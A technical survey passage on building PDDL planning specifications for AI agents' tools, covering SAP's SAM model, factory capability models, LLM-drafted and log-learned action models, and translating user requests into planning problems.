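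The experiments used 548,987 generated problems. Each started from a business object's initial state, and the goal was to reach particular status values. The problems covered 371 of the 404 kinds of object. For the other 33, procedures outside SAM set every value that isn't already true at the start.

| | Plans that always succeed | Plans with unavoidable dead ends allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 10.4% | 80.5% |
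| Kinds of object with every test problem solved | 194 | 274 |

All but six of the 441,884 plans in the right-hand column took less than half a second to find. A longer run on the unsolved fifth of the problems proved a little under half of them impossible and left the rest undecided. Some goals were contradictory, such as requiring an object to be both awaiting approval and already released. Since a program generated the goals, 80.5% isn't a success rate for requests from real users.

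The heuristic was essential, because a search without one solved only 19% of the problems. Preparation can still take up most of the planner's time. In *Planning@SAP*, Hoffmann, Weber and Kraft's slides show a run on the full model that took 1.76 seconds in total. The planner spent 1.31 seconds filling in the actions' parameters and about 0.01 seconds searching, during which it evaluated seven states.

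### What SAP's model left out

SAM has no conditions that link different business objects, although real links exist, such as when an action on one object creates another. A planner that uses SAM can arrange the steps for a quote or for a purchase order, but the user has to know that one should follow the other. Hoffmann and colleagues expected that a richer model could express these links with ordinary planning constructs, but the search might then become a problem. For goals involving 103 objects at once, the planner evaluated 38,665 states, compared with 529 when it handled the same objects one at a time. They thought that about a dozen objects would still be manageable.

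The model also has no costs or durations, so the planner can't compare processes by cost. The model doesn't describe how to handle a failed check, which depends on the customer's business, and it omits some information that must pass between steps, such as security tokens. An agent that calls these transactions would therefore need additional specifications of their arguments and access rights.

SAP never shipped the planner as a product. Hoffmann and colleagues built it into two process design tools and received positive comments from SAP's software architects, but the process engine was not connected to the services behind SAM's actions. A partner organization agreed to a pilot with customers but withdrew during the 2008–2009 financial crisis. All three researchers later left SAP. There are no data on whether the plans saved anyone money.

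Hoffmann and colleagues say that reusing SAM reduced the modelling cost of planning to zero. That is fair if only the planner is counted, but SAP had already paid for the model. About 200 people worked on it part-time over more than five years, with a dedicated editor, training courses, naming rules and a council of senior architects. SAP paid for this because the model also produced code. A company without such a model is unlikely to build one on this scale just to order its agent's tool calls.

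### Generating PDDL from factory models

Manufacturing has a more recent version of the same idea. Nabizada, Wirt and colleagues (2026), in *From Capability Models to Automated Planning*, generate PDDL from Asset Administration Shells, a standard format for describing industrial equipment. The files describe a machine's *capabilities*, such as moving a carrier from one conveyor belt to the next. Two labels on each condition determine what it becomes in PDDL:

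| Label for its role | Label for its value | Result in PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| requirement | equal | a fact that must be true |
| requirement | not equal | a fact that must be false |
| assurance | equal | add effect |
| assurance | not equal | delete effect |

The program also reads the object types, the objects, the starting state and the goal from the files, following references from one machine's file to another's. Nabizada and colleagues tested it on models of a laboratory production line with 30 conveyor segments, seven stations and four carriers. It generated 9 actions, 11 predicates and 45 objects from nine equipment files in about 0.3 seconds, and Fast Downward accepted the result without manual editing.

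An engineer can compare layouts by changing only which conveyor segments are connected and generating the PDDL again. In a comparison of four layouts, the shortest plan for making one product has 35 steps with a particular inner conveyor path, and 59 or 65 without it, depending on whether a second inner path is available. The product takes the same route in every layout. The path shortens the plan because empty carriers can use it to get out of the way. The search took between 7 and 219 seconds.

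Both projects remove the translation work, but the saving is smaller than at SAP because Nabizada and colleagues built the nine equipment files by hand. SAP already had an accurate source that existed for another purpose. An engineer who fills in the equipment files doesn't have to learn PDDL but still has to know every requirement and effect. Delete effects need their own entries, so an engineer can forget one just as easily as in PDDL. The program also doesn't translate numbers or durations.

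Some companies have something similar on a smaller scale. Many order systems contain a table of permitted status changes, such as "pending to dispatched" and "pending to cancelled". If the software enforces that table, a short program can turn it into preconditions and effects. A diagram in the documentation is less reliable, because developers can change the software without updating the diagram.

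### What current tool standards provide

Tool standards don't contain such a model. MCP comes closest with four yes/no hints, called annotations, which have cautious defaults. According to the Model Context Protocol blog post, a tool without annotations is assumed to be one that may change or destroy things, isn't safe to repeat and reaches outside systems. The post also mentions five proposals for new annotations.

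The read-only hint is the most useful one because a generated specification for a read-only tool can be nearly complete. If the hint is true, the call changes nothing outside the agent, so the developer can leave the delete effects empty. The add effects are then just the information the call returns, which an output schema lists.

OpenAPI, a widely used format for describing web APIs, covers requests and responses. It can also list the permissions a request needs, which are a kind of precondition, but it has no standard field for other preconditions, such as "the order is pending", or for what a request changes.

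Arazzo, a companion format to OpenAPI, records sequences of calls that somebody has already worked out. The OpenAPI Initiative, which maintains both formats, describes these workflows as having explicit dependencies, inputs, outputs and conditions. Its announcement shows that in version 1.1 a step can have a `dependsOn` list of steps that must finish first, and `successCriteria` that test the response. To work out new sequences, a planner would still need a description of each tool.

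If a workflow for orders with vouchers makes the dispatch step depend on the voucher step, a program that treats `dependsOn` as a precondition can reproduce the unwanted voucher. Arazzo workflows are better used as tests, since each one is a sequence that the domain file should accept.

| What a planner needs | MCP | OpenAPI | Arazzo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required inputs | yes | yes | for each step |
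| Outputs | optional | yes, if the response has a schema | for each step |
| Preconditions on the world | no | permissions only | only the order of steps in one workflow |
| Changes to the world | a few yes/no hints | no | no |

A developer who starts from any of these formats still has to match names across tools and write the conditions and effects that concern the world, including all the delete effects.

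### An estimate for 100 tools

The following estimate is for one developer who knows PDDL, has access to test accounts and works without a language model's help. It assumes that 60 of the 100 tools only read data, and that the other 40 consist of 30 with good documentation and 10 with hidden conditions, delayed effects or results that depend on data. The hours are guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

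| Work | Tools | Hours per tool | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary, planner and test setup | – | – | 40 |
| Read-only tools | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Well-documented tools that change something | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Difficult tools that change something | 10 | 16 | 160 |
| Tests for all tools that change something | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| **Total** | | | **460** |

At 35 hours a week, the 460 hours of work would take about three months. The ten difficult tools account for 180 of those hours, including their tests. A developer could leave these tools out of the planner's catalog at first and have a person handle requests that need them, which would reduce the initial work to 280 hours.

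The estimate depends heavily on how many tools only read data. With 80 read-only tools, 15 well-documented ones and 5 difficult ones, the total falls to 300 hours. Reliable read-only hints also shorten the check for forgotten delete effects. If the catalog uses 80 predicates, a full grid of tools and predicates has 8,000 cells, but only 3,200 belong to the 40 tools that change something. Checking those 3,200 cells at ten seconds each takes about nine hours.

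If 20 tools change each year and each update takes half the original effort, maintenance adds about 40 hours a year, plus the time to notice the changes.

SAP's experience suggests that these figures may be too low for complicated business software. If its 200 people spent a tenth of their time on SAM for five years, they put in 100 person-years, or about 66 hours per transaction. The estimate in the table is 7 hours, before testing, for an average tool that changes something. But SAP's modelers were designing the software's behavior as well as describing it.

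An existing model of the SAM type would supply most of the conditions and effects for the 40 tools that change something, which account for 280 of the 460 hours. If the program that converts the model takes 80 hours to write, the total drops to about 260 hours. The saving would be far larger for a catalog of SAP's size, because writing specifications for 2,418 transactions by hand at 7 hours each would take around ten person-years, while the conversion program would take little longer to write than for 40 tools.

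## Specifications written by language models or learned from call records

The estimate of 460 hours for 100 tools assumed that a developer writes every action by hand. It takes less time to have a language model draft the actions from the tools' documentation, or to have a program infer them from records of past calls. The planner's guarantee holds only if the resulting domain file is exact or wrong in a safe direction, so the kind of error each method produces matters as much as the number of errors.

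### Drafting actions from text

Most systems that turn text into PDDL use the same loop. A language model drafts the actions, a parser checks the syntax, and a planner tries to solve a sample problem. The model then receives any error messages and revises its draft. In some systems, a person corrects whatever is still wrong.

In 2023, Lin Guan, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested an early version in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*. They gave GPT-4 short descriptions of 41 actions from three domains: a household robot, parcel logistics and tire changing. GPT-4 wrote one action at a time and added each new predicate to a list for use in later actions. It then repeated the process with the complete list, because an early action may need a predicate that is only added later. For example, the list may have no predicate for a closed cupboard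 until GPT-4 writes the action for opening furniture.

The finished files contained over 400 literals (single preconditions or effects). Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors, three in syntax and 56 factual. In one factual error, GPT-4 let the robot pick up an object that had other objects stacked on top. The household domain had 53 of the errors. Logistics, a standard planning benchmark that GPT-4 had probably seen in training, had two.

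The students described the factual errors in plain English, and GPT-4 edited the PDDL. In one message, they pointed out a missing delete effect: the robot can no longer pick up an item after mashing it. Fixing the 56 errors took 59 messages, partly because GPT-4 twice introduced a new error while correcting an old one. With the corrected files, Fast Downward found valid plans for 95% of 27 household tasks and all 21 logistics tasks. When GPT-4 wrote the plans, it succeeded on 15% of the household tasks and none of the logistics tasks. The high success rates depend on experts first reading all 41 actions and finding the errors.

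### Replacing the expert with tools

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that corrects its own PDDL files without human help. Like a coding assistant, it chooses its next step from the current state of the files. It can edit them, check the syntax or run Fast Downward. If no plan exists, it receives details such as which actions have preconditions that nothing can satisfy. It can also send a finished plan to a second language model, the plan reviewer, which compares the plan with the original description. The reviewer doesn't see the PDDL, so it judges only whether the steps make sense.

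The test set had 106 problems from four domains. Laule and colleagues ran every plan in a simulator that the agent could not use while writing the files. They ran each configuration once and sorted the outcomes into four levels:

| Configuration | Invalid syntax | No plan found | Plan fails | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent, DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Same model, no plan reviewer | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
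| Same model, steps in a fixed order | 19 | 2 | 25 | 60 |
| Full agent, Gemma 4 31b | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |

The success rate in the first row is 89.6%. With the same model, the better of two earlier PDDL generators reached 45.3%. DeepSeek reached 74.5% by writing plans directly, but it solved no problem with more than 100 objects.

The third column of numbers, which matters most for tool use, covers cases where the files parsed and the planner found a plan, but the plan didn't work. With DeepSeek, this happened in 9 of the 104 cases where the planner found a plan, and with Gemma in 31 of 96. A few of these failures may come from the step that converts plans into the simulator's format, which lost about 2% of correct plans in a separate test.

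The plan reviewer helped most in the one domain that Laule and colleagues invented for the study, in which a robot arm sorts rings on pegs. The success rate there was 93% with the reviewer and 40% without it. The drafts often let the arm take a ring from underneath another, which the reviewer could detect from general knowledge of how stacked rings behave. That knowledge doesn't include a shop's private rules, so the reviewer has no basis for rejecting a plan that breaks the undocumented 20-euro minimum for vouchers.

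The agent also writes a new domain file for every problem, whereas a shop needs one file that works for all its requests. A file that yields a working plan for one problem may still contain errors that show up only on other problems.

### Error messages help, but a second opinion may not

*Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation* (Kagitha, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a dozen ways to generate PDDL with four open models. The descriptions given to the models already stated the rules in English, such as that the robot can pick up a block only if its hand is empty, so the models had to translate the conditions but not discover them.

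Even so, one draft was rarely enough. On two main domains, drafting the files and then revising them twice using the planner's error messages gave the best result in six of eight combinations of model and domain. Revision lost its advantage without the error messages. Generating the file in Python and then translating it into PDDL worked about as well as one round of revision with error messages, so it is useful when running the planner takes a lot of compute.

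They also tried restricting the model's output to text that fits PDDL's grammar. In a block-stacking domain, this gave working plans for 38% of problems, compared with 36% without the restriction. In a logistics domain, it gave no working plans.

Using a planner helped more on large problems. When Kagitha and colleagues went from 10 blocks to 50, the success rate of models that wrote plans directly fell to zero. The success rate of models that wrote PDDL in a single draft fell by no more than 20%, because describing 50 blocks takes more text but no more reasoning about how to move them.

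Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, examined the domain files themselves. They had nine models from 2024 and 2025 generate about 100 files in three ways: the whole file at once, one action at a time, or one part of an action at a time. The last method is their own system, GRAN2PLAN, which writes an action's parameters, then its preconditions, then its effects. Each model had up to three chances to correct a file using a parser's error messages.

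| Method | Parses at first | Parses after corrections | Precondition F1 | Effect F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 32.4% | 87.0% | 57.1 | 60.8 |
| One action at a time | 64.9% | 93.3% | 64.1 | 69.8 |
| GRAN2PLAN | 61.1% | 92.7% | 63.6 | 70.0 |

F1 compares a generated action with the one in a correct reference file. *Precision* is the share of generated preconditions that appear in the reference, and *recall* is the share of reference preconditions that appear in the generated action. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a generated `dispatch_order` requires the order number but omits *pending*, its precision is 1, its recall is ½ and its F1 is 67 out of 100. The average generated action in this study scored slightly lower. Files that didn't parse appear to count as zero, so the average among GRAN2PLAN's valid files is closer to 69.

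Preconditions scored lower than effects with all three methods. Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that descriptions usually state what an action does but leave many of its conditions implicit. GRAN2PLAN used about 2.5 times as many model calls as writing one action at a time, with no clear gain. Even with the most expensive model, writing all the files one action at a time cost only $22.48, or about 22 cents per file.

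In another test, a second model reviewed each action using a checklist, which made the files worse. The precondition F1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 65.9 to 61.4 when the same model reviewed the actions at the same settings, and to 55.2 when the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The reviewers often suggested removing conditions that the action needed, which makes a specification permissive.

The reviewer in PDDLCoder helped, perhaps because it read plans instead of actions. A plan that moves a ring from under another is probably easier to spot than a line missing from an action. But the two studies also used different models and domains, and stronger models than either tested now exist. A developer who wants a model to review a domain file should probably have it read sample plans too.

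### Why a valid file can be wrong

A parser and a planner can establish little about a draft specification, as two mistakes in the shop example show. In one, the draft omits the delete effect of `dispatch_order`, and in the other, it makes `dispatch_order` require a voucher.

| Check | Missing delete effect | Invented voucher condition |
|---|---|---|
| The file parses | missed | missed |
| The planner finds a plan | missed | missed |
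| Generated plans run on the real tools | found only if the planner picks the wrong order | missed, because the plan works and adds a voucher |
| Known good plans run in the generated file | missed | found, if one of them has no voucher |
| Comparison with a correct file | found | found |

Researchers therefore often test plans from the generated domain file in the correct one, and vice versa. *SPAR* (2025), which generates domain files for aerial robots, does this with the validator VAL. The first test checks whether the generated file is too permissive, and the second checks whether it is too strict. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* also scores both tests and treats a large gap between the scores as a sign that the file is too general or too restrictive. These tests can still miss an absent delete effect if every sampled plan happens to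 have the calls in a workable order. Testing sequences that must fail, such as "find, dispatch, apply", reveals the omission every time.

Comparing files line by line can mark a correct action as wrong, because a generated file may use different names for the same facts. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) avoids this by matching preconditions and effects by meaning. It scores a draft by the fraction of the correct preconditions and effects that the draft recovers, so an invented precondition doesn't lower the score. F1 penalizes inventions, but a file can have a high F1 and still lack a condition that a plan depends on. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher argue for this reason that a high F1 is not enough unless the file also passes every test.

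All these comparisons need a correct domain, which a developer with a new tool catalog doesn't have. Dantas and colleagues call the problem circular, because checking a formal description requires another formal description that is already correct. A developer with a test account can partly avoid this problem by running calls and comparing the results with the domain file, since the tools themselves determine which calls succeed.

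### Learning from what calls changed

Records of past calls provide the same kind of evidence. *Contract2Tool*, by Rahul Suresh Babu and Laxmipriya Ganesh Iyer, combines these records with documentation to generate "contracts" for 100 synthetic tools. Each contract lists the facts that a tool requires and produces, along with a risk label and an optional cost.

Each record contains the tool, its arguments, the states before and after the call, whether the call succeeded and what it returned. A language model reads these records along with the tool's name, description, schema and documentation. Ordinary code then converts the model's wording into a fixed vocabulary, for example by replacing "event identifier" with the one official name for that fact, and rejects anything it can't match.

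Comparing the states before and after a call shows what the call produced. In the shop example, a record of `find_order` would have {email, pending} before the call and {email, pending, number} after it. The comparison shows that the call produced *number*, even if the tool's documentation reads only "returns order details".

Babu and Iyer found a mismatch of exactly this kind. From the documentation, several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events. The next tool needed an event identifier, so the two contracts didn't connect. The accuracy scores show the same pattern, here with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

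| Evidence | Requirements F1 | Effects F1 | Whole contract correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| Plus schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Plus documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |
| Documentation and call records, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 77% |

The first four rows are averages over several models, while the last row is for the best single model, so part of the final improvement comes from the model. A comparison using only Opus 4.8 isolates the effect of the records better. Babu and Iyer used each set of contracts to choose the next tool at 283 points in known solutions. The right tool was available at 84.1% of these points with contracts from documentation and at all of them with contracts from call records.

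They then gave agents 102 calendar, email and file tasks. The contracts controlled a filter that showed the agent only the tools it needed next; they were not used by a planner. Averaged over four models, the success rate was 0.980 with learned contracts, 0.990 with handwritten ones and 0.775 when the agent saw all 100 tools. Four models and 102 tasks make 408 runs, so the gap between learned and handwritten contracts is about four runs, all with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model.

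This is a good result for an easy version of the problem. Babu and Iyer wrote the vocabulary in advance, and for a real catalog, choosing it is a large part of the work. The tools were simulated, so none of them timed out or changed without notice. The records came mostly from successful solutions to benchmark tasks, and Babu and Iyer don't say whether they tested on separate tasks. If the tasks overlapped, the contracts were learned from records that already contained the transitions needed for the test.

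For a planner, the biggest limitation of the contracts is that they have no delete effects. A record of `dispatch_order` shows that *pending* was true before the call and false after it, but the contract has no field for facts that a call makes false. Adding one would be simple, and the records already contain the evidence needed to fill it.

Successful calls also reveal little about preconditions. If every dispatched order in the log had a voucher, the records can't show whether the voucher was necessary. A language model has to guess from the documentation, while safe action-model learning assumes that the voucher was necessary until a record shows a successful dispatch without one.

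### Learning only what the records justify

The algorithm that Juba and colleagues describe starts with the strictest possible action. Every fact is a precondition, as is the opposite of every fact, and the action has no effects. This action can never run. The algorithm then goes through the successful calls and applies two rules:

1. If a condition didn't hold before a successful call, it isn't a precondition, so remove it.
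2. If a fact changed during the call, the change is an effect, so add it.

Suppose the shop's log contains three successful calls to `dispatch_order`. In the third, the customer gave the order number by phone, so the agent had no email address.

| Call | True before | True after | Preconditions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | email, number, pending, voucher | email, number, voucher, dispatched | email, number, pending, voucher, not dispatched |
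| 2 | email, number, pending | email, number, dispatched | email, number, pending, not dispatched |
| 3 | number, pending, voucher | number, voucher, dispatched | number, pending, not dispatched |

The first call shows both of the tool's effects, which are to add *dispatched* and delete *pending*. The second call rules out the voucher as a requirement, and the third rules out the email address. The learned action has one precondition that the handwritten action lacks, *not dispatched*. Because a pending order is never dispatched, no successful call can remove this precondition, and keeping it does no harm.

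A tool effect that never appears in the log doesn't make the learned action unsafe. Suppose `dispatch_order` also marks the customer's address as verified, but every address in the log was already verified. The algorithm records no effect because nothing changed. It keeps *address verified* as a precondition, though, because that was true before every call. The planner therefore uses the action only when the address is already verified, so the prediction is still right.

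The learned file is therefore conservative, so its plans work on the real tools, by the lemma on conservative specifications. However, the planner misses some plans that would also work. With a file learned from only the first call, it can't plan to dispatch an order for a customer who gives the order number by phone, because the action still requires an email address.

A specification learned from only the first call still requires a voucher for `dispatch_order`, so the planner may again add an unwanted voucher to a plain dispatch request. Before using the file, a developer should look for such leftover preconditions, especially those that another tool can make true.

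### How many records are enough

Juba and colleagues also bound the number of logged plans that the algorithm needs. For at least 95% confidence that the learned file can solve at least 95% of future requests, it is enough to have

m ≥ 20 × (2 ln 3 × K + ln 20)

successful plans, where K counts the ways to fill in each predicate with each action's parameters. The shop's domain file has six predicates. All six fit `find_order`, which has a customer and an order as parameters. The other two actions have only an order, so the two predicates that involve a customer don't fit them, and four remain for each. (One of those two is the email address, which appeared in the `dispatch_order` example only because the facts there had no parameters.) So K is 6 + 4 + 4 = 14, and 676 plans are enough. With 100 tools and 80 predicates that each fit every tool in one way, K is 8,000 and the bound is about 350,000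 plans.

The bound covers the worst case, and the algorithm usually needs far fewer plans. For each of 12 domains from planning competitions, it recovered the real actions from at most two logged plans. One reason is that it learns about parameters rather than individual objects, so a call that dispatches one order is evidence about all orders. The original method by Stern and Juba treated each combination of action and object separately, so it could not use a record of one order to learn about another.

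The 95% figure also applies only if future requests resemble the logged ones. If the log comes from a month without refunds, the file learned from it can't handle refunds, however many plans the log contains.

### When the records mislead

The safety proof assumes that the log contains every relevant fact. Suppose the vocabulary has no fact about price, and all the logged orders cost more than the 20-euro minimum for vouchers. The algorithm cannot represent the minimum, so it will learn an action that allows vouchers on a 15-euro order. A plan that uses a voucher on such an order will fail, even though the algorithm ran correctly.

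Ordinary API logs rarely contain complete states. They show what the agent sent and received, but not, for example, whether an order was pending before the call. A developer would need to add lookups before and after each call, at least for a while, to record this information. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) recovers full actions from records in which some predicates and arguments never appear. This may eventually reduce the number of lookups.

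The proof also assumes that only the logged call changes the state. If a warehouse worker dispatches an order while the agent is running `find_order`, that single record is enough to add a false effect to the file, namely that finding an order dispatches it. A developer can manually check any effect that appears in only a few of the records where it could have appeared. The same check helps with tools whose effects depend on a condition, since the basic algorithm assumes that an action always has the same effects. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) presents a method that learns conditional effects through exploration, which requires a test account for real tools.

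### What refused calls add

Safe learning uses only successful calls. Aineto and Scala also use refusals, which show that at least one missing fact was necessary.

After the three successful calls, the only possible preconditions are *number*, *pending* and *not dispatched*. Suppose the shop then refuses to dispatch an order in the state {email, number, dispatched}. *Pending* and *not dispatched* are both false in that state, so the tool must require at least one of them. If the shop also refuses in the state {email, pending}, where *number* is the only one of the three that is false, then *number* must be a precondition.

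The most permissive action that fits all five records requires the order number and either *pending* or *not dispatched*. The strictest one requires all three. The developer thus gets a strict and a permissive specification from the same log. In Aineto and Scala's experiments, having both let an agent reach more conclusions early in learning, when the strict one still rejected most plans.

### What a person still has to check

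The two methods produce different errors. A language model's draft may be too strict or too permissive even if it parses and yields plans, so someone who knows the tools has to read each action that changes something. A safely learned file needs much less checking for failed calls, but a person must still choose the vocabulary, make sure the log records the full state, and look for unnecessary preconditions that remain.

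Combining the two methods reduces how much the developer has to read. The language model can propose the vocabulary and draft the actions, and a program can test the drafts against the log. Under Stern and Juba's limits, an action can't require a fact that was false before one of its successful calls, and its effects must include every change the log records for those calls. Suppose the draft of `dispatch_order` requires a voucher and doesn't delete *pending*. The second logged call disproves the voucher condition, and any of the three calls reveals the missing delete effect. The program can correct both errors without the developer's help. It can't find missing preconditions this way, because successful calls can't show that an action is too permissive. The developer should spend most of the review on missing preconditions, starting with tools whose calls are hard to undo.

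Having a language model draft the specifications might reduce the earlier estimate for 100 tools from 460 hours to about 280. This assumes that reviewing a draft takes ten minutes for each of the 60 read-only tools and an hour for each of the 30 well-documented tools that change something. The ten difficult tools might still take 12 hours each instead of 16, because most of that time goes into finding conditions that the documentation leaves out. The estimate also assumes that setup and testing still take 40 and 80 hours. These figures are guesses, like the earlier ones. The saving would be larger if the language model could read the tools' source code, which contains many of the hidden conditions.

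## Turning a user's request into a planning problem

Each request needs its own problem file. Users don't write PDDL, so a language model has to work out the starting state and the goal from their messages. The planner doesn't receive those messages, so if the model writes the wrong goal, the planner returns a feasible plan for the wrong task. The validator VAL accepts that plan because it checks plans against the same file.

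Suppose Ana writes "please use my voucher and send my order", and the model produces only the goal `(dispatched order1)`. The planner returns "find, dispatch", both calls succeed, and the order ships without the discount.

### Which mistakes the planner exposes

For Ana's request, mistakes in the problem file would have these results:

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| `order1` is missing from the list of objects | the parser rejects the file |
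| the starting state lacks `(pending order1)` | no plan |
| the starting state has `(pending order1)`, but the order has already gone out | the voucher call fails |
| the goal lacks the voucher | the order goes out at full price, with no error |
| the goal refers to another of Ana's orders | the wrong parcel goes out, with no error |

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that running a planner reliably exposes undeclared objects, misused predicates and missing starting facts. However, a wrong goal usually causes no error.

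In an extreme example from *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026), language models translated scheduling tasks, such as cooking a meal, directly into PDDL 2.1. The files matched 99% of the correct actions but only about 1% of the correct goals. A planner could still find plans from such files, but the plans could skip required steps, and only 0.1% of them were correct. When the models first wrote the task in a simpler intermediate form, 79.3% of the plans were correct.

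A second language model can look for wrong goals. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) accept a problem file only if it parses, fits the domain file, yields a plan that VAL approves, and satisfies a "critic" model that compares it with the original description. The model that writes the file gets up to three attempts. But the share of accepted files could be much higher than the share that matched a correct reference file. Newer models, gpt-5.5 and opus-4.7, showed the same pattern. The gap overstates the number of errors, because a file can differ from the reference and still be right, but the critic's approval doesn't prove that the goal is correct.

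### One request through Intuit's pipeline

Agarwal and colleagues give the language model a small part of the job. Their prompt describes nine kinds of request and the information each one needs. The model picks the kinds that match the user's message and extracts any values the message contains, but it writes no PDDL.

For the request "Show me 2023 Q1 detailed expense report", the model's output amounts to two logical facts, shown here with simplified names:

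```
wants(r, goal_2).
period(r, "01/01/2023", "03/31/2023").
```

Here `r` stands for the report, and `goal_2` is the prompt's label for an expense report.

The facts then go to an *answer-set solver*, a program that takes facts and if-then rules and computes which sets of facts satisfy all the rules, with every fact either given or justified by a rule. Some collections of rules have several such sets, which makes these solvers useful for puzzles and timetables. Intuit's rules are simpler and have only one, which consists of everything that follows from the model's facts. The solver, Clingo, applies rules like these, where `:-` means "if":

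```
goal(R, expense_report) :- wants(R, goal_2).
start_date(R, S) :- goal(R, expense_report), period(R, S, E).
end_date(R, E) :- goal(R, expense_report), period(R, S, E).
error("end before start") :- start_date(R, S), end_date(R, E), earlier(E, S).
```

The first three rules translate the model's labels into the vocabulary of the domain file. The last one checks for a contradiction. The dates in this request are in the right order, so the solver derives no error:

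```
goal(r, expense_report).
start_date(r, "01/01/2023").
end_date(r, "03/31/2023").
```

Ordinary code converts these facts into a problem file, with placeholders for the report and its two dates:

```
(:init (has_type r expense_report)
       (has_type r_start date) (has_value r_start)
       (has_type r_end date) (has_value r_end))
(:goal (and (report_start_date r r_start)
            (report_end_date r r_end)))
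```

Fast Downward reads this file together with the domain file and returns a plan with one call, `(expense_api r_start r_end r)`. The agent's code then fills in the two dates.

These steps produce different results for other requests. If the user gives no dates, the planner adds questions about them to the plan. If the end date comes before the start date, the solver derives an error, and the system reports it to the user without running the planner. If the user wants last quarter's profit and loss statement and a phone call to discuss it, the model names the statement as the topic of the call, and the planner schedules fetching the statement before the call.

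The rules can also correct for loose wording. The model may record that a user wants to "speak" or "talk" to someone, but the rules pass on only "video", "chat" and "phone". If a user asks to speak to a representative, the channel therefore stays unspecified, and the planner adds a question about it.

The solver can't detect errors that the rules don't cover. One example in the prompt converts "$15.90" to 15.99. If the model made the same mistake with a customer's invoice, no later step would catch it.

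### Results by type of request

Agarwal and colleagues tested the pipeline on 582 requests with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the baseline, the same model chose the calls itself through OpenAI's function calling. A request succeeded only if every call and value was right. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over five runs. The row for all complete requests is the average of the nine kinds, weighted by number of requests.

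| Requests | Number | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 in the pipeline | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit and loss report, complete | 70 | 22.86 | 98.57 | 81.43 | 100 |
| Charge lookup, complete | 33 | 81.82 | 100 | 96.97 | 93.94 |
| All complete requests for one thing | 391 | 56 | 97 | 87 | 97 |
| Contact with a person, incomplete | 47 | 0 | 91.49 | 0 | 85.11 |
| Two APIs, one using the other's output, complete | 20 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 70 |
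| Three linked APIs, incomplete | 16 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 62.5 |

The 76-point gain on profit and loss reports exaggerates the pipeline's advantage. GPT-3.5 alone did far better than GPT-4 alone on the same 70 requests, even though it is the weaker model. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 asking unnecessary questions about complete requests. The baseline's prompt included instructions to ask about missing values and anything ambiguous, and GPT-4 seems to have overdone it. A better prompt might have closed much of the gap. Across all complete requests for one thing, the pipeline's advantage was 41 points with GPT-4 but only 10 with GPT-3.5.

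The planner contributes none of that advantage. Agarwal and colleagues say it adds nothing when a complete request has a single goal, because the solver's facts already amount to a plan. In the expense report example, the facts include the report and both its dates, so only one call is possible. Such requests make up two thirds of the test, and the improvement on them comes from the intermediate facts and the rules.

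The planner has more to do when information is missing or one call needs another's output. On the 16 incomplete requests for three linked APIs, the pipeline with GPT-4 always chose the right calls in the right order. All its failures were in extracting values, which it did correctly 75% of the time. With only 16 requests, the true rate of correct extraction could easily be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

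The baseline scored zero on every type of request that involved several APIs, including 15 complete requests for two unrelated things. GPT-4 could usually handle a single API call, so the test setup probably limited the baseline as well. GPT-4 also generated the test requests, and the researchers hand-picked the ones they considered representative, so real customers' requests are probably less tidy.

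### Letting the model write the whole problem file

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system, has the language model write much more. A person supplies the domain file and one worked example, which pairs a problem description with its problem file. From the description of a new problem, GPT-4 writes the objects, starting state and goal. After the planner finds a plan, GPT-4 translates it into English.

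Liu and colleagues tested LLM+P on 140 robot planning tasks from seven domains. With a worked example in the prompt, it produced correct plans for 97 tasks, compared with 24 when GPT-4 planned by itself with the same kind of example. Without the example, LLM+P solved none. In the prompt they published, the predicate names appear only in that example. Without it, GPT-4 invented a predicate `empty` for the robot's arm and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table.

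Most of LLM+P's failures came from mistakes in the problem file, such as a missing starting fact that made the problem unsolvable. In one domain, GPT-4 didn't specify which floor tiles were next to each other, so the robots couldn't move, and LLM+P solved none of the 20 tasks. An agent can at least notice this kind of failure, because the planner finds no plan.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) compared problem files from several models with correct ones in three simple domains to measure how often a file looks right but isn't. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best model, which had extra training on the task, reached 34.2%.

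Two files are hard to compare fairly because they can express the same goal in different forms. In the shop, `(dispatched order1)` and `(and (dispatched order1) (has-number order1))` are equivalent for an order that is still pending, since the agent can't dispatch it without its number. Zuo and colleagues therefore add to each goal every fact that must hold whenever the goal does. They then turn both files into graphs of objects and facts, and check whether the graphs match, ignoring the objects' names.

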